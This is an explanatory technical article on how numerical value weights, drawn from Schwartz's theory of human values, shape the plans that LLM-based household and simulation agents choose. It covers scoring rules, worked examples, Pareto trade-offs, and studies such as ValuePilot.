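# Value vectors for LLM agents: how stated value weights shape the plans an agent chooses

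## What is a value vector, and why give one to an LLM agent?

A value vector is a list of numbers that sets how much weight an artificial agent should give to each of several things, such as its own safety, pleasure and achievement, and the state of its surroundings. Researchers give value vectors to agents built on large language models (LLMs) when they want the agents to choose their own activities instead of waiting for orders. Much of this work takes place in simulated homes. For example, a hungry agent with no assigned task might be in an untidy room and have to choose what to do first.

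Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, use this case to separate two problems. The first is working out how to eat and how to clean, which a capable planner can do. The second is choosing which to do first. Knowing how to do both gives an agent no reason to start with either one, and a value vector is one way to supply that reason.

An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it observes a situation, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. *The Shadow Self* (2026) describes the model as the agent's reasoning and decision-making core, in contrast to older agents that follow a fixed policy. An embodied agent acts through a real or simulated body in a physical space. The hungry agent is an embodied LLM agent whose simulated body has levels of energy and fullness that rise and fall. A persona describes who the agent is to be, in words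 ("a tidy person who dislikes surprises"), in numbers, or in both. A value dimension is one kind of thing that an agent can care about, and the value vector, written **w**, holds one weight for each dimension. "Caring" here means that the weight affects the agent's choice, and implies nothing about feelings.

Suppose the four dimensions are security, pleasure, achievement and care for surroundings. One persona might have the weights (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) and another (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6). The first agent will probably eat and the second tidy up, but the choice also depends on how hungry the agent is and how messy the room is, because the usual scoring rule multiplies each weight by the amount a plan would achieve on that dimension and adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues define a persona this way, as a fixed list of non-negative weights on seven dimensions that they adapted to household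 life.

### Instructions, needs and values

An agent can act because a user instructs it to. If a user asks for a clean kitchen, the agent cleans the kitchen regardless of its own hunger. Most embodied agents work this way and do nothing without a request.

A need that has fallen too low is another source. *Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) gives its simulated characters five needs (fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy), each on a scale from 0 to 10. A character follows a day plan in 15-minute steps, and a need that its activities do not meet has a set chance of dropping by a point. Once a need reaches 3 or lower, the program describes the condition in words, such as "very hungry", and asks the language model whether the plan should change. A character whose next full meal is three hours away may then have a snack.

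To test how strongly this mechanism works, Wang, Chiu and Chiu took eight characters, set one need to zero at the start of a simulated day, and compared the time each character spent meeting that need with the time spent on a normal day. Unwell characters spent on average 156% more time on their health, tired ones 56% more on rest and hungry ones 35% more on food. Lonely characters increased their social time by only 12%, and bored ones spent 9% less time on fun. The researchers point out that characters already do something enjoyable for 11 of the 18 simulated hours on a normal day, so a shortage of fun disappears early. The system may also relieve boredom too easily because it counts activities such as helping regular customers with their medication as fun. It labelled 44.4% of the activities in one simulated day as fun, while volunteers labelled only 10.4% that way.

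Needs alone, however, don't always give an agent a reason to act. If the agent's fullness is at 5, nothing triggers a meal, and nothing triggers tidying unless the day plan includes it. Zhang and colleagues' main objection to needs-driven agents is that signals such as hunger are reactive and can't settle a conflict between, for instance, achievement and pleasure when neither is urgent. A standing set of value priorities can settle such conflicts, and its weights apply even when nothing has gone wrong. An agent with a high weight on care for its surroundings therefore has a reason to tidy a room that nobody has complained about.

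The contrast is real but not sharp. Someone could give each need its own threshold, and those thresholds would work rather like priorities. Hunger also still affects a value-driven agent. It changes how much a meal would improve the agent's physical security, but not the weight on security.

### Schwartz's theory of basic human values

Many of these projects take the dimensions of their value vectors from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Attitudes and norms, by contrast, usually concern particular actions or objects. He derives ten values from three requirements that every society faces: the needs of individuals as biological organisms, coordinated social interaction, and the survival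 and welfare of groups.

| Value | What it aims at | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Partly openness to change, partly self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success through competence, by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
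| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Acceptance of the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
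| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The values in the table form a circle, with universalism next to self-direction. Conformity and tradition share one wedge because both subordinate the self to what others expect. The further apart two values lie on the circle, the less similar and more antagonistic their underlying motives are.

Each value's position depends on the consequences of acting on it. Someone who pursues personal success is likely to gain authority over others, and authority makes further success easier, so achievement is next to power. Pursuing success also tends to interfere with helping others, so achievement is opposite benevolence. Seeking novelty undermines old customs, so stimulation is opposite tradition. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. People in those samples differ a great deal in which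 values they rank highly, but much less in which values they find hard to combine.

A person can hold two opposed values. In a later summary of the theory, Schwartz (2022) notes that people pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings, rather than in a single act. An agent that plans a whole evening can do the same, because a sequence of actions can serve both novelty and tradition even though a single action rarely will.

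In Schwartz's theory, the priority of values relative to one another matters most. When people rate values one by one on his questionnaire, they rate most of them as mildly to very important, so we learn little from a high rating for benevolence alone. Almost any action promotes some values at the expense of others, and a person's ranking of those competing values should predict the action.

In a laboratory game that Schwartz describes, 90 participants in Israel each divided money between themselves and an unseen partner. Cooperating meant keeping the equivalent of €1 and giving €0.80, which meant forgoing €0.20 they could have had. Schwartz split the group at the median on benevolence and again on power. Of those high on benevolence and low on power, 87% cooperated. In each of the other three groups, including the one high on both values, between 35% and 43% did. Caring about others had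 little visible effect on people who also cared about power. The sample is small, and Schwartz says that this and the other value–behaviour studies he presents alongside it are correlational. He also cites experiments in which bringing a value to mind changed what people chose.

All of this is a theory about people. Applying it to machines is a modelling choice, and the evidence from 67 nations does not transfer with it. A language model has no organism to keep alive and no group whose survival depends on it, so the derivation of the ten values does not apply. The match between theory and vector is loose in other places too:

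- People adjust their values to their circumstances. Workers whose jobs give them freedom come to value self-direction more, and people who live through hardship come to value security more. A fixed vector stays as it is.
- A value affects a person's behaviour only when something in the situation activates it. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, stress that values work through attention and feeling and do not determine behaviour directly. A scoring rule applies every weight to every choice.
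- A programmer can put high weights on power and universalism together, a combination that the circle makes unusual in people.

The number of dimensions also varies. Schwartz and co-workers later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. *Human Values Matter* (2026) keeps the original ten for agents in a simulated community, and the household version has seven. A designer might want to change the list because of conflicts like the hungry agent's. Eating keeps the body well and tidying keeps the environment in order, but both could count as security in Schwartz's sense. His ten values would barely capture that conflict, so Zhang and colleagues split security in two.

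The theory offers designers a vocabulary that people can understand, a prediction about which dimensions should conflict, and decades of human data for comparison. That seems reason enough to use it, as long as nobody takes its use as evidence that the agent has human motives.

### From a text game to household agents

An early version of the idea comes from work on LIGHT, a text-based fantasy adventure game in which characters talk, act and show emotions. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Value*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tried to predict a character's next move, and they inferred the character's value priorities from its short description in the game.

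They trained BERT, a small language model, on everyday scenarios that crowd workers had labelled. The workers answered questions such as "If you value benevolence, would you do or say this?", with "yes" counted as +1, "no" as −1 and "unrelated" as 0. The trained model could then score any piece of text on each of Schwartz's ten values. Its ten scores for a character description *p* form a value vector that nobody had to write by hand. A servant in the game scored highest on conformity, tradition and security.

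The same model scored the possible moves. Another part of the system first picked the three candidates that best fitted the context, and the value model re-ranked these by their distance from the character's profile:

u(a) = √ Σᵥ (fᵥ(p) − fᵥ(a))²

Here fᵥ(p) is the description's score on value v, and fᵥ(a) is the candidate move's score on the same value. The paper calls this distance "utility" and describes maximising it, though presumably the agent should choose the move with the smallest distance. This rule matches moves to the character's profile, whereas later agents use a weighted sum. A move that serves security far more than the profile suggests counts as a worse fit under the matching rule, but a weighted sum would reward it.

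Re-ranking improved predictions only slightly. Accuracy in predicting actions rose from 54.5% to 56.4% in settings that had appeared in training and from 55.4% to 57.5% in new ones. Dialogue prediction improved by 0.3 points in both. The value model could only reorder three candidates, which limited how much it could improve the results. The agent was also still predicting one turn at a time, not planning its own day.

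That changed once large language models could write and revise plans. Humanoid Agents added needs to such a planner in 2023. Chen, Zhangshiyin and Song (2024), in *Towards Humanoid*, presented what they call the first value-driven humanoid agent architecture built on LLMs. The architecture turns values into specific goals that guide long-term behaviour and uses basic needs to adjust single actions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-Driven Autonomy*, introduced D2A, an agent that chooses its daily activities based on its desires. The household agent with explicit numerical weights followed in 2026. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) also lists ASVO, a related system for several interacting agents that draws on social value orientation, the psychology of how people weigh their own outcomes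 against those of others.

### Two uses, and three standards of faithfulness

People want value-driven agents for two purposes. One is to simulate human beings, for psychology experiments or to populate a virtual world. Yehudai and colleagues hope that a model with a particular set of values can stand in for a person who holds them, and many such models for a population. Their prompts give the model one dominant value at a time ("a person who greatly values power"). But Yehudai and colleagues also cite research in which up to 53% of people had no single dominant value. This is a good argument for a vector, since its list of weights can describe people who don't fit a single label.

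The other purpose is to act for a particular user. *Communication-Efficient Desire Alignment for Embodied Agent-Human Adaptation* (2025) describes a simulated home in which a stand-in for the user has hidden value attributes and receives only a vague description of the task. The stand-in picks its goals according to those values, keeps them to itself and answers the agent's questions with hints. The agent has to work out what this user wants and may get the user's values wrong, whereas the hungry agent in the untidy room received its weights directly.

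For either purpose, the agent should be faithful to the values, meaning its behaviour should match them. There are several standards for judging this match, and it is easy to mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

Rank alignment is how well the order of an agent's stated weights matches the order of priorities that an observer infers from its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues measure it by having a language model infer the agent's preferences from its trajectory, the sequence of states and actions it went through. They compare the inferred ranking with the true one using a weighted form of Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 when the two rankings agree completely.

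Matching the **numerical weights** is a stricter test than matching their order. Weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) have the same order, but under a weighted sum they imply different trade-offs. With the first set, an agent should give up one unit on its top dimension for anything more than 1⅔ units on the second. With the other set, it should require more than 15 units. An agent that treats both sets alike can have perfect rank alignment and still ignore the sizes of the weights.

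**The behaviour of people who hold those values** can also serve as the standard, in place of the vector. Yehudai and colleagues check whether values and behaviours correlate in their models as they do in human studies, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, judge agents against records of real behaviour. An agent can match the vector's order and weights and still fail this test by being too consistent. In Schwartz's money game, 13% of the people who were high on benevolence and low on power still declined to cooperate. A group of agents with the same priorities that cooperated every time would be a poor simulation of those people, although that consistency would be fine for a user who wanted a cooperative assistant.

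## How do weights decide which plan is preferred?

The usual scoring rule, a weighted sum of value gains, is called linear scalarisation. Zhang and colleagues apply it to a whole trajectory:

ΔV(τ) = Σₜ **w** · Δ**V**ₜ(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ₋₁)

The symbol τ stands for the trajectory. At each step t, Δ**V**ₜ is a list of seven numbers, one per value dimension, that measure how far the action aₜ advanced or set back that dimension. These numbers depend on sₜ, the state of the home and the agent's body at that moment, and on hₜ₋₁, what the agent has already done. The dot means "multiply each number by its weight and add the results". The agent should look for the trajectory with the highest total.

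The rule assumes that we can separate what an action changes from how much the agent cares about the change. Zhang and colleagues want the gains to be objective, meaning that they depend only on what happened, such as cleanliness rising by 5 units or knowledge by 2. The weights capture everything personal about the agent. A designer can therefore score a trajectory once and then work out how a hedonist and a tidy person would each rank it. *ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also separates the scores of actions from the preferences of a particular user.

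The separation between weights and gains holds better for some dimensions than for others. Two people can usually agree that a floor is cleaner than it was, but they may disagree about how much pleasure a board game brings. Someone who hates board games gets less pleasure from one than someone who loves them, even if both care about pleasure equally. A weight on pleasure can't express that difference, so the gains would have to vary from person to person. Weights also can't be negative, so a persona can be indifferent to novelty but can't dislike it.

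### A worked example

This invented example uses two of the household dimensions, Hedonism (pleasure and comfort) and Stewardship (care for the home). Hedonism has weight p and Stewardship has weight 1 − p, where p is between 0 and 1. The living room is a mess, and the agent has time for one of three plans.

| Plan | Gains (Hedonism, Stewardship) | Score | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
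| Play | (8, 1) | 1 + 7p | 2.4 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Clean | (1, 8) | 8 − 7p | 6.6 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Tidy, then play | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Playing scores 8p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 7p. The mixed plan always scores 5 because its two gains are equal. It beats playing when p is below 4/7 and cleaning when p is above 3/7, so the agent chooses it only when p is between about 0.43 and 0.57. The agent cleans below that range and plays above it.

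The weights at which an agent switches between two plans depend on how much it gains and loses on each value. Playing instead of cleaning gains 7 on Hedonism and loses 7 on Stewardship, so the two plans tie when the weights are equal. Playing straight away instead of tidying first gains 3 on Hedonism and loses 4 on Stewardship. If p is the weight on Hedonism and 1 − p is the weight on Stewardship, these plans tie when 3p = 4(1 − p), which gives p = 4/7.

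Changing the weights between switch points doesn't affect the choice. The agent plays whether p is 0.6 or 0.9, but raising p from 0.55 to 0.6 increases the Hedonism gain from 5 to 8 and cuts the Stewardship gain from 5 to 1. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) warn about this lack of proportion in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, using the example of a power system where doubling the reward for output need not double the output. A weight isn't a share of time either, so p = 0.6 doesn't mean that the agent spends 60% of the evening on fun.

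Anyone who tests an agent by varying its weights has to allow for these jumps. Zhang and colleagues varied the weights on Hedonism and Stewardship in steps of 0.1, from all the weight on one to all the weight on the other. In the invented example, only one of those eleven settings, p = 0.5, would produce the mixed plan.

### Compromises that no weights select

If tidying first takes longer than expected and the mixed plan yields only (4, 4), its score is 4 whatever p is. Playing scores more than 4 whenever p is above 3/7, and cleaning scores more than 4 whenever p is below 4/7. At least one of these conditions always holds, so the mixed plan never wins. Yet neither of the other plans beats it on both dimensions, because playing leaves the room in a mess and cleaning leaves almost no time for fun. Someone who wants a decent evening in a decent room might well prefer the mixed plan, but no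 value of p represents that preference.

A plan is Pareto-efficient if no other available plan does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. The (4, 4) plan is Pareto-efficient. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) calls the result of an efficient plan "supported" if some set of weights selects the plan, and "unsupported" if none does.

We can plot each plan as a point on a graph, with Hedonism on the horizontal axis and Stewardship on the vertical axis. Plans with the same score lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The score rises as this line moves outwards, so the last plan it touches is the preferred one. The straight line between playing and cleaning passes through (4.5, 4.5). A plan at (5, 5) lies beyond that line, so some weights make it the preferred plan. A plan at (4, 4) lies behind it, so playing or cleaning always scores higher, whatever the weights.

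This problem can't arise if the set of all achievable results, together with everything worse than them, is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Every efficient solution is then optimal for some choice of weights, according to a theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design. A household agent has no such guarantee, because it chooses from a short list of separate plans. In the worst case, where the efficient results curve inwards all the way, linear weights reach only the two extremes, as *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) illustrates. Such an agent would either only play or only clean, whatever its weights.

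A fair defence of the linear rule is that an agent may be able to mix plans over time. An agent that plays one evening and cleans the next averages (4.5, 4.5), which beats (4, 4) on both dimensions. Hayes and colleagues point out that when an agent can mix plans like this, combining the plans that linear weights select is enough to cover the efficient compromises too.

That works if only the average over many evenings matters. But if a user judges each evening by its lower-scoring dimension, playing and cleaning both score 1, so alternating between them also averages 1, while the (4, 4) plan scores 4 every time. If the same user first averaged the gains on each dimension and then took the lower average, alternating would score 4.5 and beat the (4, 4) plan. Hayes and colleagues want designers to decide early whether satisfaction comes from single outcomes or from averages. They give medical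 treatment as an example of the former, since a patient cares about the result of their own treatment. A linear rule gives the same answer either way, so a designer who uses one may never notice that there is a choice to make.

### How the situation moves the switch point

When the agent can only play or clean in the messy house, the switch point is p = 1/2. If the house is already tidy, cleaning yields only (1, 3). Cleaning then scores 3 − 2p, playing still scores 1 + 7p, and the two tie at p = 2/9. An agent with p = 0.3 therefore cleans in the messy house and plays in the tidy one, with the same weights. An observer who saw it only in the tidy house might think it was a hedonist. To infer an agent's values from its behaviour, we need to know what its options were and what each would have achieved.

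The same fact can help people set weights. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, note that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing from actual alternatives. A designer could ask a user what they would do in each house. The answer "Clean the messy one, but play in the tidy one" places p between 2/9 and 1/2 without the user having to name a number.

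The agent's own earlier steps also change what later steps achieve. In Zhang and colleagues' example, reading a book in a dark room adds to Enrichment (their dimension for the quality of everyday experience) only if the agent turns on the light first. Turning on the light may add almost nothing by itself, so an agent that scores one action at a time might skip it. To find the better plan, the agent has to score the two steps together.

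Repeating an action also adds less to the score each time, so wiping a table for the tenth time gains almost nothing on Stewardship. Without these diminishing returns, the linear rule would favour repeating the best-scoring action for ever. Zhang and colleagues set no formula for the decline. The language model that scores the trajectory judges which actions are similar, and cleaning two different surfaces doesn't count as repetition.

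With diminishing returns, even a one-sided persona eventually does other things. Suppose that each repetition of playing or cleaning in the messy house yields half the gains of the time before. At p = 0.6, playing scores 5.2 and cleaning 3.8, so the agent plays first. A second round of play would score only 2.6, so it cleans next. At p = 0.9, the first three rounds of play score 7.3, 3.65 and about 1.8, all above the 1.7 for cleaning, so the higher weight delays cleaning until the fourth turn. This reduces the problem with compromises, because a long enough plan can combine one-sided actions into a balanced evening.

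### Why the size of a weight means little by itself

Doubling every weight doubles every plan's score, so the ranking stays the same. The weights (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 1.6) describe the same persona because only the ratio between them affects the choice. Some designers therefore make the weights add up to 1. Berga (2026), in *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations*, does this for ten Schwartz values in a simulated world that people and artificial characters share.

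Zhang and colleagues put each weight on a scale from 0 to 1 but don't require a persona's weights to add up to a fixed sum. If one persona's weights are all twice another's, it gets twice the total score for identical behaviour and counts for more in any average across personas. We can still fairly compare two agents that have the same persona, but we learn little from comparing the total scores of two different personas.

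Doubling the weights can also change behaviour if the score includes anything besides the weighted values. Berga combines the weighted value score with separate terms for social norms, fairness and possible deception. If the value weights didn't have to add up to 1, doubling them would reduce the influence of those terms. An agent that picks plans at random, favouring those with higher scores, would become more predictable, because doubling widens the gaps between scores. A language model that reads the weights in its instructions may also react to their absolute size. Zhang and colleagues' instructions describe 0 as indifference and 1 as a high preference, so (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1) seem to describe different people, even though the formula ranks plans identically for both.

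The scale of the gains matters more. Suppose someone records Stewardship on a scale half as wide, so that playing yields (8, 0.5) and cleaning (1, 4). Nothing in the house has changed, but the switch point falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and an agent with p = 0.4 switches from cleaning to playing. To restore the old behaviour, the designer would have to double the weight on Stewardship relative to the weight on Hedonism.

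Hayes and colleagues define a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective adds to the score, which is more exact than the usual reading of a weight as a value's importance. Linear rules work well for resources traded on an open market, the example in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), because the market sets a price for each unit, and that price can serve as the weight. Tidiness and pleasure have no market price, so somebody has to decide what counts as one unit of each, and that decision affects the agent's choices as much as the weights do.

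Designers usually normalise objectives that come on different scales, as *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) notes, but this can remove information the agent needs. A common method scores the worst available plan 0 and the best 1 on each dimension. If the only plans are playing and cleaning, playing scores (1, 0) and cleaning scores (0, 1), whether the house is messy or tidy. The switch point is then 1/2 in both cases, so the agent's choice no longer depends on how much cleaning the house needs.

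In Zhang and colleagues' study, the language model that scores trajectories gives each step a number from −10 to 10 on every dimension. The planning instructions, however, describe a score from 0 to 10 for the whole trajectory. A tidy-up of a dozen small steps could earn well over 10 on Stewardship when the scorer adds up the steps, but no more than 10 on the planner's scale. The same weights may therefore imply one trade-off when the agent plans and another when the researchers score the trajectory.

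Even on a fixed scale, a weight affects the choice only if the available plans differ in how much of that value they offer. If nothing in the home offers a chance of achievement, or if every plan offers the same amount, the weight on achievement can't change which plan is preferred, however large it is.

### Other ways to rank plans

A designer who wants the agent to be able to choose the (4, 4) evening needs a different rule. Several exist, but a persona's weights mean something different under each, so weights that work well under one rule need adjusting before they are used under another.

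The simplest change is to set a minimum level. The agent then maximises one dimension among the plans that reach the minimum on the others, which is called the ε-constraint method. A minimum of 4 on Stewardship rules out playing, and the mixed plan beats cleaning by 4 to 1 on Hedonism. Stewardship now has a threshold instead of a weight. No score on another dimension can make up for a shortfall, because any policy that fails a constraint ranks below any policy that meets them all, as Roijers and colleagues explain. Stewardship above the threshold doesn't affect the choice, except perhaps to break a tie.

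This suits safety requirements, but a badly chosen minimum can rule out every plan. In the tidy house, a full clean gains only 3, so no plan could meet a minimum gain of 4. For a home, it probably makes more sense to set the minimum on how tidy the room ends up than on how much tidier it gets.

Under a strict order of priorities, or lexicographic rule, any improvement on the top dimension outweighs any amount of improvement on the ones below it, so only the order of the weights matters, not their sizes. People may mean something like this when they ask to minimise something, and a language model can miss it. Ceyhan built an interface in which a language model turns plain requests into settings for an optimiser, and tested it on past data from the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. In one session, with 449 orders and 284 couriers, the user asked for the smallest possible delivery delay.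 The model gave delay a weight of 0.8, and the total delay was 288 minutes. When the user asked for less delay, the model repeated the same weights and got the same result. On the next attempt it raised the weight to 0.9, which cut the delay to 285 minutes but lengthened the couriers' journeys to pick-up points from 633 minutes to 668. The model switched to a strict order only when the user asked for that method by name. Even then the delay stayed at 285 minutes, and Ceyhan notes that the company's optimiser doesn't guarantee the best solution.

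Target levels suit bodily needs, which can be fully met. If an agent's target for fullness is 7 out of 10 and a meal adds 5 points, the meal removes a shortfall of 5 when fullness is 2, but only 1 when fullness is 6. With a target, the weight multiplies the shortfall that the meal removes, so it has no effect once the agent has reached the target.

Ceyhan describes a more general rule of this kind, the achievement scalarising function. It subtracts the target from the result on each dimension, multiplies the difference by the weight, and ranks plans mainly by their worst dimension. With targets of (4, 4) and equal weights, the mixed plan ranks first because it meets both targets, while playing and cleaning each miss one target by 3. The weighted Chebyshev method also uses the worst dimension. According to *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021), it can find every efficient compromise whatever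 shape the set of options has, but it sometimes returns inefficient ones.

The weights in such a rule can have the opposite effect from the one a designer expects. If both targets are 0, which all three plans exceed, and the weights are 0.9 for Hedonism and 0.1 for Stewardship, playing scores 7.2 on Hedonism and 0.1 on Stewardship. Its lowest score is therefore 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the mixed plan and 0.8 for cleaning. The rule picks cleaning, although Hedonism has nine times the weight, because the large weight inflates the surplus on Hedonism and leaves Stewardship as the lowest score. If the targets are 10, which no plan can reach, the same weights inflate the shortfall on Hedonism instead, and the rule picks playing. Interpreting such a persona correctly therefore requires knowing its targets as well as its weights.

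ValuePilot ranks actions by pairwise outranking, which compares plans two at a time. For each pair, a formula turns the difference between the two plans on each dimension into a degree of preference from 0 to 1. The method multiplies each degree by that dimension's weight and adds up the results. A plan's final score is its average advantage over the other plans minus its average disadvantage.

Luo and colleagues' formula, 1/(1 + e^(−difference)), turns a lead of 3 points into a preference of 0.95 and a lead of 7 points into 0.999. A large lead on a value therefore counts for little more than a clear one, so the value's weight acts more like a number of votes for the leading plan than a multiplier on the size of the lead. The size of this effect depends on the scoring scale. ValuePilot's own action scores run from −1 to 1, and over such small differences the formula is nearly a straight line,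 which keeps the results closer to those of a weighted sum.

In the invented example, the (4, 4) plan still loses at every p under outranking. Outranking also makes the choice depend on plans that nobody would pick. If the agent chooses between playing and cleaning with p = 0.55, playing wins under both outranking and the weighted sum. Suppose the agent can also clean less thoroughly, with gains of (1, 5), which is no better than cleaning on Hedonism and worse on Stewardship. Under outranking, cleaning now comes first, with a score of about 0.15 against 0.11 for playing, because cleaning beats the new plan clearly and playing beats it only narrowly. Under the weighted sum, playing still wins by 4.85 to 4.15, since each plan's score depends on that plan alone.

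## By what routes can the weights be put into an agent?

A designer can write the value weights into a prompt and let the language model make the trade-offs, or have a separate program use the weights to score plans. The designer can also train the model, or alter its internal activity while it runs, so that it favours some values without being given any weights.

### Weights in the prompt

Take a persona with weights of 0.8 on pleasure, 0.4 on care for surroundings, 0.3 on security and 0.1 on achievement. A designer could describe it to a language model in three ways.

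| Form | What the model reads | What the form loses |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | "Pleasure 0.8, surroundings 0.4, security 0.3, achievement 0.1", with definitions of the values and the scale | None of the weights, but nothing makes the model multiply and add |
| Words | "You care strongly about pleasure, moderately about your surroundings and security, and little about achievement" | The order of surroundings and security, and the size of every gap |
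| Named type | "You are a hedonist" | Everything except which value comes first |

Naming a type also adds traits that aren't in the vector. A language model may associate hedonists with luxury and idleness and so neglect housework, even though care for surroundings has the second-highest weight in the vector.

Giving the weights as numbers preserves the most information, and Zhang and colleagues' household agent receives them this way. But the model still has to turn the numbers into a choice, and it may not treat 0.8 as twice 0.4. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on queries that came with target values and an intensity for each. The responses changed unevenly as the requested intensity varied, and a strong target tended to dominate when there were several.

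Researchers have tested verbal prompts more closely, but on written advice rather than agents' plans. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used questionnaire answers from 152 Americans to score each person's 19 Schwartz values relative to that person's average. Scores above 1 became "strongly prioritizes", scores between 0.5 and 1 became "moderately prioritizes", and so on down to "much lower priority". These cut-offs give 0.51 the same label as 0.99 but a different label from 0.49. Such labels would probably hide the step from 0.55 to 0.6 in the messy living room example, where the agent's plan changed from a mixed evening to only play.

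Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, then advised each person on 132 invented dilemmas. Another language model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. The rank correlation between the person's values and those in the answer was 0.29 when Llama was given the full verbal profile. It was 0.13 when Llama was given only the person's age, gender, politics and ethnicity, the same as when it was given no information about the person.

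A more selective prompt worked better. For each dilemma, a program multiplied the person's score on every value by that value's relevance (0, 0.5 or 1) and put the top two values in the prompt. The prompt also named up to two relevant values that the person ranked below average and told the model to give them lower priority. This raised the correlation to 0.37. In a smaller test, leaving out the low-priority values lowered the correlation from 0.363 to 0.295, about the level of the full profile. The main benefit may therefore have come from telling the model which values to give lower priority.

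Here the program uses the numerical weights to choose which values go into the prompt but leaves out the weights themselves, so the language model weighs the chosen values against each other without them. Two people with the same chosen values get the same prompt, even if one cares far more about the top value than the other does.

Human readers noticed less of a change than the correlations suggest. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the presence of the targeted values at 4.62 in these answers and 4.44 in answers that ignored the person's values.

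### A separate decision rule

ValuePilot makes the trade-off outside the language model. A neural network estimates how each action affects six values (curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness), and a fixed procedure combines these estimates with the user's weights.

To create training data for the network, Luo and colleagues had GPT-4 write household scenarios that involved certain values without naming them. For instance, a choice between a familiar option and an unfamiliar one involves safety and curiosity. For each scenario, GPT-4 proposed ten actions and scored them on each value from −1 (strongly against it) to 1 (strongly for it). In a fresh session, GPT-4 then had to identify the values from the text alone, and the researchers discarded any sample where the answer didn't match the original list. Four reviewers also removed implausible or inconsistent material, which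 left 11,938 scenarios and 100,255 actions. The researchers used these to train the network, which is built on a small language model called T5, to predict the scores.

The user gives each value a weight p between 0 and 1, which ValuePilot converts before using it:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(p − 0.5)))

This pushes weights towards 0 or 1, because Luo and colleagues expect people to give moderate ratings even when their preferences are strong. A weight of 0.8 becomes 0.95 and a weight of 0.4 becomes 0.27, so the ratio between them rises from 2 to about 3.5.

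The next step adjusts the network's scores. If ρ is an action's score on one value, the adjusted score is:

r = 0.7ρ + 0.3(1 − | |ρ| − p′ |)

The second part rewards an action whose effect on the value is about as large as the user's weight on it. It ignores whether the effect is good or bad, so for a user who gives safety a weight of 1, an action that fully supports safety gets about 1, but one that fully contradicts it gets only about −0.4. ValuePilot then multiplies the result by a factor between 0.5 and 0.73, depending on how much the scenario involves that value.

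The last step is the pairwise ranking described in the previous section. Luo and colleagues use a version of PROMETHEE, an outranking method from the 1980s. Suppose a storm is coming, and the agent can go out to watch it or stay in. The user weights curiosity at 0.8 and safety at 0.4, and the first two rows give invented scores for the earlier steps' output.

| | Curiosity | Safety |
|---|---|---|
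| Score for going out | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Score for staying in | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Preference for going out | 0.574 | 0.332 |
| Preference for staying in | 0.426 | 0.668 |
| Converted weight | 0.953 | 0.269 |

Going out leads by 0.3 on curiosity, which the ranking formula turns into a preference of 0.574. Staying in leads by 0.7 on safety, which becomes 0.668. Multiplying each preference by its value's converted weight and adding the results gives totals of 0.64 for going out and 0.59 for staying in. With only two actions, the final score is the difference between these totals, so going out wins by 0.05.

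Without converting the weights, ValuePilot would have made the opposite choice from the same scores. With the unconverted weights of 0.8 and 0.4, going out scores 0.59 and staying in scores 0.61. A plain weighted sum with those weights also favours staying in. ValuePilot can therefore depart from the user's numerical weights to match what people with those weights would do.

Luo and colleagues tested that match on 40 people, just over half of them students. Participants rated the importance of the six values, practised on three scenarios, revised their ratings and then ranked the possible actions in 11 further scenarios. The researchers asked them to follow their stated values, so their choices were probably easier to predict from those values than everyday choices would be. Several language models received the same ratings, definitions of the values and two participants' answers as examples.

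One measure calculated the share of actions that the predicted ranking and the person's own had in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, then averaged those shares. ValuePilot scored 73.2% on average, and GPT-5, the best of the language models, scored 69.2%. A random ordering of ten actions would average 55%, so both scores are less impressive than they look. ValuePilot also predicted the person's first choice 46.1% of the time, compared with 38.0% for GPT-5.

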